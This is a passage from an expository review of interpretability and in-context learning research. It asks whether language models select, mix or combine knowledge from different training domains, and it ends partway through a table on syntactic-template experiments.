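A commercial language model that combines two fields well may have done so itself or imitated a document that already did. Its training text is usually too large or too secret for anyone to tell which. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models on data they generate themselves. Because they know every source, they can write a prompt that no source in the training data could have produced. Given such a prompt, a model that selects one source will answer as that source would, a model that mixes sources will give each source's answer some probability, and a model that combines sources will give an answer that requires more than one of them.

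### Choosing between families of functions

The best-known experiment of this kind uses numbers instead of words. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on about a billion lists of number pairs. Each list alternated random inputs with the values of one function f at those inputs: x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. The model had to predict each f(x) from x and the pairs before it. The function changed from list to list and came from one of several families, just as each document in the mixture formula comes from one of several sources.

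In one version, every function was a weighted sum of 20 inputs. Functions in the "dense" family had 20 nonzero weights, while those in the "sparse" family had only two. The researchers tested the model with 16 pairs per prompt. The family matters here because 16 pairs are too few to determine 20 weights, but are usually enough to find two if the solver knows that only two are nonzero.

A model trained on equal shares of sparse and dense functions did about as well on each family as a model trained only on that family, while each specialist did badly on the other family. The mixed model had therefore inferred the family from the prompt, with almost no loss of accuracy. Uneven training mixtures gave similar results, and so did a mixture of dense linear functions and small neural networks. Larger models were generally better at selecting the right family, and a model with 0.2 million weights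 was relatively poor at telling dense functions from sparse ones. These results are good evidence for the claim about domain inference, with families of functions standing in for domains.

However, the model did not always select one family. The team varied the number of non-zero weights from very few to all 20. At both extremes, the mixed model's predictions were nearly identical to those of the matching specialist. With about four non-zero weights, they fell between those of the two specialists.

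Averaging explains this result at least as well as combining does. The model outputs a single number, and training penalised the square of its error. Under that penalty, when the family is uncertain, the best prediction is the average of the two families' predictions, weighted by the posterior. However, the network did not follow the mixture formula exactly. The data contained no noise, so no function with two non-zero weights could fit 16 pairs generated by a function with four. An exact Bayesian predictor would have ruled out the sparse family and matched the dense specialist's predictions. The network apparently treated a nearly sparse function as partial evidence for the sparse family.

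### Adding a line to a wave

Yadlowsky and colleagues tested combination more directly with two dissimilar families of functions, straight lines and cosine waves, each with a single input. A model trained on both could continue either one. They then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. In a mixture, each list comes from either a line or a wave, whereas a sum adds the two at every point, so the wave rises or falls with the line's slope.

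The model could fit the line and the wave separately but not their sum, even though addition is one of the simplest ways to combine them. When either one made up most of the sum, the predictions were reasonable, since the function was close to one the model could fit. When both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and poorly supported by the examples.

This failure is evidence against easy synthesis, but confinement doesn't quite predict it either. A model confined to one family would have drawn the best-fitting line or wave. Neither family could have produced the examples, so calculating the posterior would mean dividing zero by zero, and the mixture formula gives no prediction. Training had never rewarded or penalised anything the network did with such a list, so its output was a by-product of fitting other lists.

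In the same models, performance also depended on training coverage within a single family of functions. Waves with frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 made up fewer than about 100 of the billion training examples. Predictions stayed accurate as frequencies became less common, but failed at frequencies this rare. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on a general ability to extrapolate beyond them.

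### Two answers at once

Language models can also divide their predictions between tasks, as Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) showed in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Their prompts contained 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order, and they measured the probability the model gave to each task's answer to a new question. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, which have all since been superseded.

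In one set of prompts, some examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits and others gave it in English, French or Spanish words. For one such prompt, which ended in "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave one of the four correct answers a probability of 52 percent and the others between 11 and 22 percent each, for a total of 98 percent. In other prompts, each example named a country's capital, named its continent or wrote the country's name in upper case. In every set of tasks, each model gave appreciable probability to at least two tasks, but rarely equally. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming the capital, and all three models almost never returned the last letter of a word when other examples asked for the first.

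Large models' training data may have included lists of mixed examples, so the team also trained a GPT-2-style model with 86 million weights from scratch. Each of its tasks was to copy the character at a particular position in a string of eight, and each training prompt contained examples of only one task. The researchers then gave it prompts in which some examples copied the second character and others the sixth. With equal numbers of each, the model gave about half its probability to each answer, and as the researchers changed the proportions, the probabilities changed to match. A second model, trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9, behaved similarly.

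This graded response is surprising under the mixture formula. If 12 examples support one task and 8 support another, and each example provides 2 nats of evidence, the majority task should win by about 3,000 to 1. A model that matches the proportions in the prompt instead gives the majority task a probability of 60 percent. That would be correct if the source chose a task afresh for each example, but the small model's training data included no such source.

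The confinement argument relies on the posterior concentrating on one source in this way, but the minority task kept its share in these prompts. The result may not extend to ordinary documents, because a list of separate examples is easier to read as a mixture than a paragraph of prose. It is still evidence against the idea that a transformer must commit to one source before it can answer.

The model assigns probability to several tasks, but each sampled answer performs only one, so the result doesn't show synthesis. Xiong and colleagues describe some answers as compositions, such as a sum written in French, but the prompt already contained 20 examples of sums written in French. The models also tended to continue with a single task after the first token of an answer, as a mixture does, which the team called "generation collapse".

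The team also looked for a cause inside Llama-3 8B, using task vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that represent the task a model has inferred. The vectors from mixed prompts lay between those for the separate tasks, at positions that reflected the mix of examples. When the researchers inserted a weighted average of two tasks' vectors, the model gave probability to both answers. But it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than with a real mixed prompt, and its probabilities followed the weights less closely. Averaging task vectors can therefore produce the effect but does not fully explain it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) supports part of this explanation. In the attention heads it examines, the examples in a prompt contribute to the task representation by approximate addition, and none clearly dominates at that stage.

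Among Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, the larger ones generally ranked more of the correct answers near the top when given six tasks. The 7-billion and 14-billion models also closely matched the proportions of the examples.

### How many tasks it takes to go beyond them

Both experiments tested models on blends of a few sources. A model might behave differently if it were trained on too many sources to treat one by one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a set of eight regression weights. The model saw up to 16 inputs with noisy outputs and had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The team trained models on anywhere from a handful to about a million different tasks, then tested them on tasks they had never seen.

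Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they compared the network with a memorising predictor, which applies the mixture formula to the training tasks, and a generalising one. Here the generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the weights to the examples while discouraging large values. It is the best possible method for this problem if the task could be any set of weights drawn from a bell curve.

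With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely tracked the mixture formula, doing well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression far faster than the mixture formula did. Training on more examples of the same tasks revealed a threshold. Below roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks, the extra examples moved the transformer back towards the training tasks. Above that, they moved it closer to ridge regression, even though the number of tasks had not grown. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks.

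In one test, which resembles the sum of a line and a wave, they created new tasks at points along the path between two training tasks. A model trained on 32 tasks did no better than the mixture formula on these blends. With 1,024 tasks it did better than the formula but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression even at the midpoint. Training on enough tasks can therefore make blends easy for a model that would otherwise do poorly on them.

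The number of tasks required also grew slowly, roughly doubling each time the number of weights doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 weights to 65,000 with 32. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the model cannot have succeeded by seeing something close to every task and must have learned how to fit weights.

Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian, though Wurgaft and colleagues argued that this depends on the assumed prior. Either way, the model generalises beyond the sources it was trained on. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces the change to two separate limits. With more tasks, memorising them takes longer, but the general method takes about as long to learn as before, so the network learns it first. At a higher number of tasks, the network also lacks the capacity to represent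 each one separately.

Variety within each family was not enough for the model that failed to add a line to a wave. It had seen a new function in almost every list, far more variety than the threshold requires, but it had seen only two families. A blend of two weight sets is another weight set, whereas a line plus a wave is neither a line nor a wave. Variety within a domain seems to teach a model that domain's general method, but not how to combine the domain with another.

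### One combination can teach others

The obvious remedy is to include some combinations in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained one GPT-2-style model on five kinds of wave, each on its own. A second model had the same amount of training, but with weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x in place of the fifth wave. This was the only combination it saw in training. The table shows the average squared error after 31 to 40 examples in the prompt.

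| Function in the prompt | Trained on single waves | One kind of sum in training | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x alone | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.040 |
| sin x and cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.0470 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
| sin 2x and cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| All four waves | 0.1840 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

None of the sums in the table appeared in either model's training. The first model repeated the failure that Yadlowsky and colleagues had found. The second did much better on most of the new sums, and its error on the sum of all four waves was more than 200 times smaller than the first model's. It had learned something about addition that applied to other pairs. The exception was the sum of sin x and cos x, where the first model was fairly accurate and slightly better than the second.

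Products were harder. On the product of all four waves, which neither model had seen, the model trained on single waves did no better than random guessing, with an error of about 0.05. Training on one kind of product reduced the error to 0.010, and training on four kinds reduced it to 0.007. Compositions, in which the output of one function becomes the input of another, were the hardest. The inner function changes the range of inputs to the outer one, which may then receive values unlike those used in training.

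The team found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3 on functions, so extensive pretraining did not supply the missing step. They also tested Llama-2 on a practical task, calling software tools. They trained one version only on requests that needed a single tool, and another also on requests that needed several. They then tested both on new combinations of tools. With 16 multi-tool examples in the prompt, the first version got 26.3 percent right and the second 32.0 percent. This gain is much smaller than the one for sums of waves, though the second version was also slightly better at single-tool requests.

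### Chains of steps

A sum applies the same operation whatever its parts are. But in many questions that span two fields, a result from one field feeds into the other. In the lawyer's question, for example, the judgement about the hospital's care depends on the drug level.

For chains, the most important condition is whether the model writes down intermediate results. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used six functions, each a random table that replaces every letter with another. They trained small transformers on 80 percent of the possible sequences of a given length and tested them on the rest. Models trained to give only the final output scored exactly zero on new sequences, even those with two steps. Models trained to write the result of each step were nearly perfect at lengths from two to six.

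Pruthi and colleagues found a reason why earlier studies had reported much better results without intermediate steps. Different sequences of ordinary text operations, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels, often produce the same output, so a model can succeed on a new sequence by treating it like an equivalent one from training. When the team removed even weak equivalences between the training and test sets, accuracy was 4 percent, compared with 70 percent when every test sequence had an equivalent in training. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B showed the same effect. Llama-3-8B got substantially better at predicting what programs output when its fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly better otherwise.

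Models that write out their steps still need training data that covers the positions where functions can appear. Their accuracy, like that of the other models, fell when functions appeared at positions in the sequence where they had rarely or never appeared in training.

A theoretical result explains why intermediate steps matter so much. If a composite task was never in the training data, its prior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however many examples the prompt contains. The predictor can only mix the tasks it knows. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, point out that a model working through a plan never has to recognise the composite task as a whole. It only has to recognise each step. With K steps and N worked examples, they bound the error by

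Σₖ (βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

where the sum runs over the K steps. Here αₖ measures how quickly the examples distinguish step k from other tasks the model knows, βₖ reflects how hard that step is to identify, and εₖ is the gap between the real network and the ideal predictor. The errors add up, so one badly learned step can spoil the whole chain. In a test with Llama-3.2-3B, a plan for seven-digit addition worked more steadily when it used operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition. A plan that required other seven-digit additions along the way did worse than answering directly. The theory assumes that someone supplies the plan, and finding one is a separate problem.

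*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a model that learns the parts but not the whole. It tests a method, developed by Lake and Baroni, that trains a network on thousands of tiny invented languages. In each language, made-up words stand for colours and a few rules determine how phrases arrange them. The network is given 14 examples and must interpret new phrases. The paper's transformer got 95 percent right on the standard test.

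They then gave the transformer a language with two rules, f and g, including examples of each rule applied to the other's output. It never got phrases that applied f, then g, then f again right, and it succeeded on g, f, g 2.6 percent of the time. When the researchers posed the inner part and the outer step as separate questions, it answered both correctly in at least 98.8 percent of cases. About 80 percent of its wrong answers on f, g, f were what applying f three times would have produced, much as the confinement claim would predict for domains.

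The same network scored 95 percent on rules that paired a familiar form with a familiar pattern in a combination absent from training, about the same as on pairings it had seen. Willkomm and colleagues also cite an experiment on visual puzzles in which removing two-step combinations from training cut accuracy on three-step ones from 87 to 21 percent.

Examples in the prompt are an unreliable substitute for practice in training. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave language models five examples of a composite task, along with examples of the simple tasks that made it up. The simple examples could make answers to the composite question worse, possibly because they made it seem more likely that the prompt called for a simple task. Presenting each simple example as a composite one with missing steps, to show where the simple task belonged, helped.

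### From toy models to language models

Models' ability to select sources well is the finding most likely to carry over to current models, since it appears in models trained on numbers and in models trained on text, and tends to improve with size. It is harder to tell whether the failures carry over. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3 and Gemma-3 repeated some of them, which suggests that small network size is not the only cause. But those models are small by current standards, and the experimenters mostly trained them to answer immediately. Current models usually write out their reasoning first, and the results on chains suggest that this makes a large difference.

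Greater scale could help or hinder generalisation. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, making the smaller transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalised, because it could memorise more. Widening their larger transformer had no such effect. Real training data is also far more varied than the data in these experiments, though variety within fields does not guarantee practice at combining them.

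Combinations are harder to define in language. An experimenter can say exactly which family a function belongs to and what the sum of two functions is, but there is no agreed definition of the sum of pharmacology and negligence law. Yadlowsky and colleagues raised this difficulty and tried to bring their experiment closer to language by turning the numbers into tokens. The model hardly learned anything, so they could not tell whether the same failures would appear.

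Perhaps the biggest difference is that toy training sets often leave out combinations on purpose, while real ones contain expert reports, textbooks and forum answers that draw on several fields. In this respect, a language model is more like the network trained on one kind of sum than the one trained only on single waves. This weakens the premise that a model needs many documents about a particular pair of domains. Reports on collapsed bridges and faulty accounts also apply a specialist's finding to a legal standard of care, and a model might learn that pattern from them and use it with pharmacology. If so, its performance should depend on how familiar the type of combination is, as well as on how often the two fields appear together. Combining contract law with number theory would still be difficult, because the two rarely appear together and the type of combination is unfamiliar.

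## What can be read from inside language models

In experiments on small models, researchers infer how a network treats its sources from the answers it gives. They can also examine a network's internal activity, which helps with full-sized language models because nobody can list their sources. As a transformer processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every token; these vectors are called hidden states. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the hidden states. Andreas used a probe in the encyclopedia experiment to identify the type of author.

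A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain some information, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe that separates legal text from medical text might rely on traces of the word "plaintiff", which would be there even if the model had not inferred the domain. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether its answers change.

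### Reading the domain before the answer

Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested whether a question's domain can be detected inside a model before it writes any of its answer. Their paper, *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, covers four small models: Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini-3.8B, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions were about mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. Half came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and half from specialised collections. For each question, the researchers took the hidden state of the last token at every layer and calculated the standard deviation of its values. They plotted these standard deviations layer by layer and called the resulting curve a trace.

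Traces from the same domain clustered together, and the differences between domains generally grew in deeper layers. But mathematics and biomedicine overlapped, especially in Gemma-2B, and in Llama2-7B only law stood out clearly.

The team then varied the style of the prompts, using 12 datasets from mathematics, medicine and law. The prompts differed in their instructions, in whether the questions were multiple-choice or open-ended, and in whether they had the usual chat formatting. In Phi-3-mini, which has 32 layers, the traces varied with style up to about layer 16, particularly for law, and were stable after that. Fine-tuning the models on particular fields also left most traces largely unchanged.

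This stability supports the inference claim, but a standard deviation is a crude summary of thousands of numbers. A trace might partly reflect question length, for example, because legal questions are often long. Measuring at the last token is also risky. In a pilot experiment with other models, *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found that the last token's hidden state in multiple-choice prompts clustered by the answer letter the model was about to give, not by the content of the question.

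Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also used the hidden states to choose a model for each question. They trained a small classifier on Phi-3-mini's hidden states for 4,000 questions. Their system sent mathematics questions to a version of Phi-3-mini fine-tuned on mathematics, biomedical ones to a medical version, and the rest to the original. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with this method, with choosing by the known domain, and with choosing by DeBERTa, a separate model they trained to classify the text of the question.

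| Test | Known domain | Hidden-state classifier | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (mixed subjects) | 68.3 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.0 | 56.0 | 39.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5.7 | 14.4 | 6.0 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 25.8 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| USMLE (medicine) | 22.8 | 24.1 | 22.8 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 48.7 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| Average | 35.2 | 39.5 | 35.0 |

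The researchers report a 12.3 percent relative improvement, or 4.3 percentage points, and about 95 percent of it came from the two mathematics tests. However, a classifier that recognised every mathematics question would have sent them all to the mathematics version and scored 40.0 on GSM8K. The hidden-state classifier scored 56.0, so it must have sent at least 16 percent of the GSM8K questions elsewhere. Because its advantage came from departing from the domain labels, the result provides little evidence about how accurately hidden states identify a domain. They may instead contain clues about which model will do well. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) supports using hidden states to choose a model, as simple classifiers on those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were competitive with more complex methods.

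### Switching off neurons

Armstrong and colleagues tested directly whether models have separate machinery for each subject. They used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and four groups of subjects: quantitative, biomedical, elementary science, and the humanities and social sciences. A linear probe could identify the group with more than 85 percent accuracy. They then measured how each neuron, a single unit within a layer, divided its activity among the four groups. A neuron equally active for all four would have 25 percent of its activity in each. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60 percent in any one group. When they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code instead, about 1 percent of neurons exceeded 60 percent.

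Next, they switched off the 2 percent of neurons that most favoured one group and compared the damage with that from switching off random neurons. For languages and code, nearly all the extra damage was to the group whose neurons were switched off. For subjects, accuracy fell by an extra 12 to 18 percentage points on that group and 3 to 8 points on the others. This pattern is far less selective than the one for languages, though the researchers overstate it by calling it flat. Their explanation is that biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so learning from them changes mostly the same weights, whereas Chinese and English share few tokens.

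Confinement would be easier to explain if law and medicine used separate neurons, because a model could then simply not use one set. The result is evidence against such a separation. The model may still take the subject into account, because a pattern across many unspecialised neurons can affect the answer. The experiment also found one case of borrowing between domains. Switching off the neurons that favoured code cut accuracy on school mathematics problems, which are written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons.

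Larger models show specialisation when researchers group tasks by the type of reasoning they need. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks involving language, formal, physical or social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1 percent of neurons contributed most to the correct answer. They then replaced those neurons' activity with the activity the same neurons had on a slightly altered problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks of the same type and by 2.5 percent on tasks of other types.

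These categories cut across academic fields. The formal tasks include both arithmetic and code, which fits the finding about code neurons, and lawyers and doctors each need several of the four types. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons let a model do several kinds of reasoning at once without interference. For example, predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require deduction and an understanding of both motives and whether a bullet could have come through the window. If Han and colleagues are right, specialisation would help a model combine types of reasoning, though their experiments did not test tasks that require this.

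Other experiments have found neurons that matter for performance in a particular field. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), switching off the 5 percent of neurons most active on medical text reduced medical performance by 62.6 percent. These neurons may not be specifically medical, because very active neurons may matter for every subject. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active 0.1 percent for this reason. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines models that send each token through only some of their parts. Switching off the 10 percent of neurons most important to a domain caused large losses on its tasks, while switching off the same number of unimportant neurons caused small losses. Some of the important neurons were also important to other domains, so the neurons a domain depends on are not all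 exclusive to it.

### Moving a task from one run to another

Copying an internal state from one run of a model into another gives more direct evidence of what the state does. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, started with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which should continue with "Yellow". They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy question, "Plum →", and copied the hidden state at the last arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's own state with the copied vector. The second prompt contained no examples, so any information about the task had to come from the vector.

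The experiments covered 18 simple tasks, including translation and naming capitals, on seven models that are now obsolete. When the copied vector replaced the examples, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20 percent. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a letter-capitalising task, the model capitalised the letter 77 percent of the time.

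In the same month, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar vector to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The researchers gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which hid the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They added together the outputs of the most influential heads (10 in GPT-J, 100 in the largest model) and called the sum a function vector.

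Without any examples, GPT-J got 5.5 percent of the questions right on six tasks, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 percent. For Llama 2 70B, the score rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These scores cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten correct examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x', means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 1.5 percent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 percent of the time with it.

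Todd and colleagues also found that adding the vectors for simple tasks could, to some extent, make a model do a task that combined them. This is closer to synthesis than the result of Xiong and colleagues, whose averaged vectors made a model divide its probability between two tasks. But these tasks are far simpler than a legal analysis, and finding opposites is an operation rather than a field with its own facts, like law.

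Later work has found that a single vector often doesn't fully capture a task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven concepts, such as antonyms, from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. They used open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions pointed in almost unrelated directions. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to predict what followed "salty" in a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation. The antonym vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points because it encoded the question format as well as the concept.

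The team found other attention heads whose outputs depended mainly on the concept, whatever the format. Vectors built from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, though overall they had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. In every model, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common. The hidden states therefore contain an abstract version of the concept, but heads that mix concept and format do more to produce the answer. The same could be true of domains. A probe might then find "medicine" in every medical question even though the answer depended more on the question's phrasing.

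Other follow-ups report further limits:

- In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), vectors that carried a task over to another prompt formed mainly at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. Function vectors could not make Gemma 3 models do tasks without examples.
- *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector works like a single example blended from those in the prompt. It predicts, and then confirms, that one vector fails for mappings with many independent components.
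- *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies another kind of task representation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in largely different attention heads from those behind function vectors.

### The posterior inside the network

Because a network can predict well without an internal posterior, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for one in small transformers. They trained a network on sequences of the letters A, B and C from a hidden Markov model with three states. An observer who sees only the letters can calculate the posterior for the current state, which they call a belief state. If η is the row of three probabilities before a letter x appears, the new row is

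η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. The formula applies Bayes' rule after every letter.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, the points for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number hidden states to the correct points, and the mapped states reproduced the fractal. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which point belonged to which sequence, the map sent everything to the centre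 of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not created the pattern.

A network's hidden states can also keep information about the future beyond the next symbol. Similar posteriors give similar next-symbol predictions, so to separate the two, the researchers used a process with 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. Distances between the network's hidden states closely followed distances between the correct posteriors (R² = 0.95), and followed differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This time, the full pattern was visible only when the researchers combined all the layers.

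These results are good evidence that prediction can teach a network to infer hidden causes. However, the linear map is a probe, and the experiment didn't alter the belief state to see whether predictions changed. The theory extends to domains if the hidden variable is the source of a document. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) applies it to mixtures of sources, such as coins with different biases.

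There is less evidence from ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that the hidden process in the 2024 experiments generated the whole toy language, while nobody can write down such a process for English. It also cites a result that a pretrained language model, given numbers drawn from a bell curve, tracked their mean and variance and adapted when these changed. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for comparable triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. It found 13 groups of features worth testing in detail, but leaves open whether models represent abstract properties of a text, such as its mode of discourse, in this form.

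### One choice or separable parts

Much of the group's more recent work bears on whether a network represents a whole source as one choice or separates it into parts such as field and style. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side and, at each step, combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens. The token labels didn't show that the tokens had parts. Each process is described by three probabilities. A network that treats every combination as a separate possibility needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions for its posterior, while one that tracks the processes separately needs only 5 × 2 = 10.

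Accounting for 95 percent of the variation in the network's hidden states took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The five parts also occupied nearly perpendicular directions, so changing one hardly affected the others. The network could have used more dimensions, since its hidden states had 120, and versions with 480 gave similar results.

Separate tracking loses no information if the processes are independent once the tokens are known. The researchers then broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. This links the processes, because an observer who suspects a token is random should treat it as weaker evidence about all five processes. With 20 percent of tokens replaced, the network still stayed close to the separate representation, even though this made its predictions worse. With more noise, it learned the separate representation first and added dimensions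 later. Transformers therefore seem biased toward separate representations even when the data do not quite justify them.

This weakens the premise that a model learns each domain as an indivisible whole. In the earlier example of 20 fields, 10 styles and 15 tasks, a network would need 2,999 dimensions to represent every combination as a separate source, but only 42 to represent the three factors separately. Training puts strong pressure on a real network to use fewer dimensions.

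The experiment doesn't show how a network would represent two fields at once. If "field" is one factor with 20 values, their probabilities must add up to 1, so a higher probability for law leaves less for medicine. If "uses law" and "uses medicine" are separate factors, both can have probabilities near 1. Training on documents that use both fields, such as malpractice reports, may favor separate factors. The five processes also ran together throughout training, so the experiment didn't test whether a network can combine parts that appeared only separately in training.

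### Steering towards a domain

Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, tried to change a model's domain by editing its hidden states. For each of 29 roles, such as lawyer or chemist, they averaged the hidden states for 128 prompts that someone in that role might write, then subtracted the average for 128 general prompts to get a role vector. They added this vector to the model's hidden states, or removed the vector's direction from them, while the model answered 2,457 MMLU questions from eight subject areas.

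In Qwen-7B-Chat, one of seven models tested, the doctor vector raised the medical score from 62 to about 65 percent. Adding a stronger mathematician vector raised the mathematics score from 24 to 30 percent but reduced scores in law, medicine, politics and psychology by 7 to 14 percent of their original values. These results are doubtful evidence of competition between domains. The mathematics score started at about the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions, and the geneticist and chemist vectors raised it almost as much. The researchers also chose the layer and token position for each vector by its score on the same test questions, which exaggerates the gains.

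Removing the directions had even less specific effects. Removing the doctor direction lowered the medical score by 26 percent, but it also lowered the law and politics scores by 22 percent each. Removing the statistician direction lowered the mathematics score by 25 percent and the medical score by 68 percent. These broad declines suggest that the directions do more than represent a field.

*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) reports a more selective result in models that process both images and text. Fine-tuning one such model on biomedical material reduced its accuracy on a general test from 55.0 to 34.7 percent. Subtracting the biomedical trace from its internal activity restored a substantial part of the lost accuracy, while subtracting another domain's trace made performance worse. This resembles confinement, since a persistent domain state was suppressing abilities that the model still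 had. However, narrow fine-tuning had created that state, whereas ordinary domain inference responds to the prompt and may be easier for a model to revise. Biomedicine was also the only domain where the loss was large enough to measure.

No published experiment appears to have steered or removed a domain representation and measured the effect on questions that need two domains. Researchers could test this by writing the question from the widow's lawyer as a court filing and adding a medical vector to the model's hidden states. If confinement had kept the pharmacology out, the model should mention the drug's build-up more often. If the model has to choose between the two fields, its legal reasoning should get worse as its pharmacology improves, whereas if it represents them separately, it could do well on both. The test would also need an unrelated vector of the same size as a control, because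 changing the hidden states can damage answers in any field.

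## Changing the cues in a prompt

An experimenter can change the domain a model infers by rewording the prompt, which is simpler than editing the model's hidden states. The experimenter keeps the question the same and changes the grammar, names an expert for the model to play, or tells a different story around it. If the inference claim is right, the answers should change with these cues. If the confinement claim is also right, some cues should make the model leave out knowledge it would otherwise use.

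### Grammar as a clue to the domain

Fields differ in grammar as well as vocabulary, so a model could infer what kind of text it is reading from grammar alone. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* using syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. The nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template. In their main example, a trained model answers "France" to both, apparently because it has learned that the answer to a question with this template is a country.

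For a controlled test, the team took pairs of related terms from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relations like country, occupation or genre. They called each relation a domain, although a relation is much narrower than a field like law. Each domain had its own deliberately vague template. A sentence in the country domain, for instance, might state that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. The team fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 examples and then tested whether the models could supply the second term.

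The tests used five variants of each template. The table illustrates the variants with the simpler question about Paris and shows the percentage of correct answers from the post-trained 13-billion-weight model. For the last column, the researchers used a template from another domain, such as a genre sentence for a place and its country.

| Variant | Illustration | Domain's own template | Another domain's template |
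|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | Where is Paris located? | 94 | 40 |
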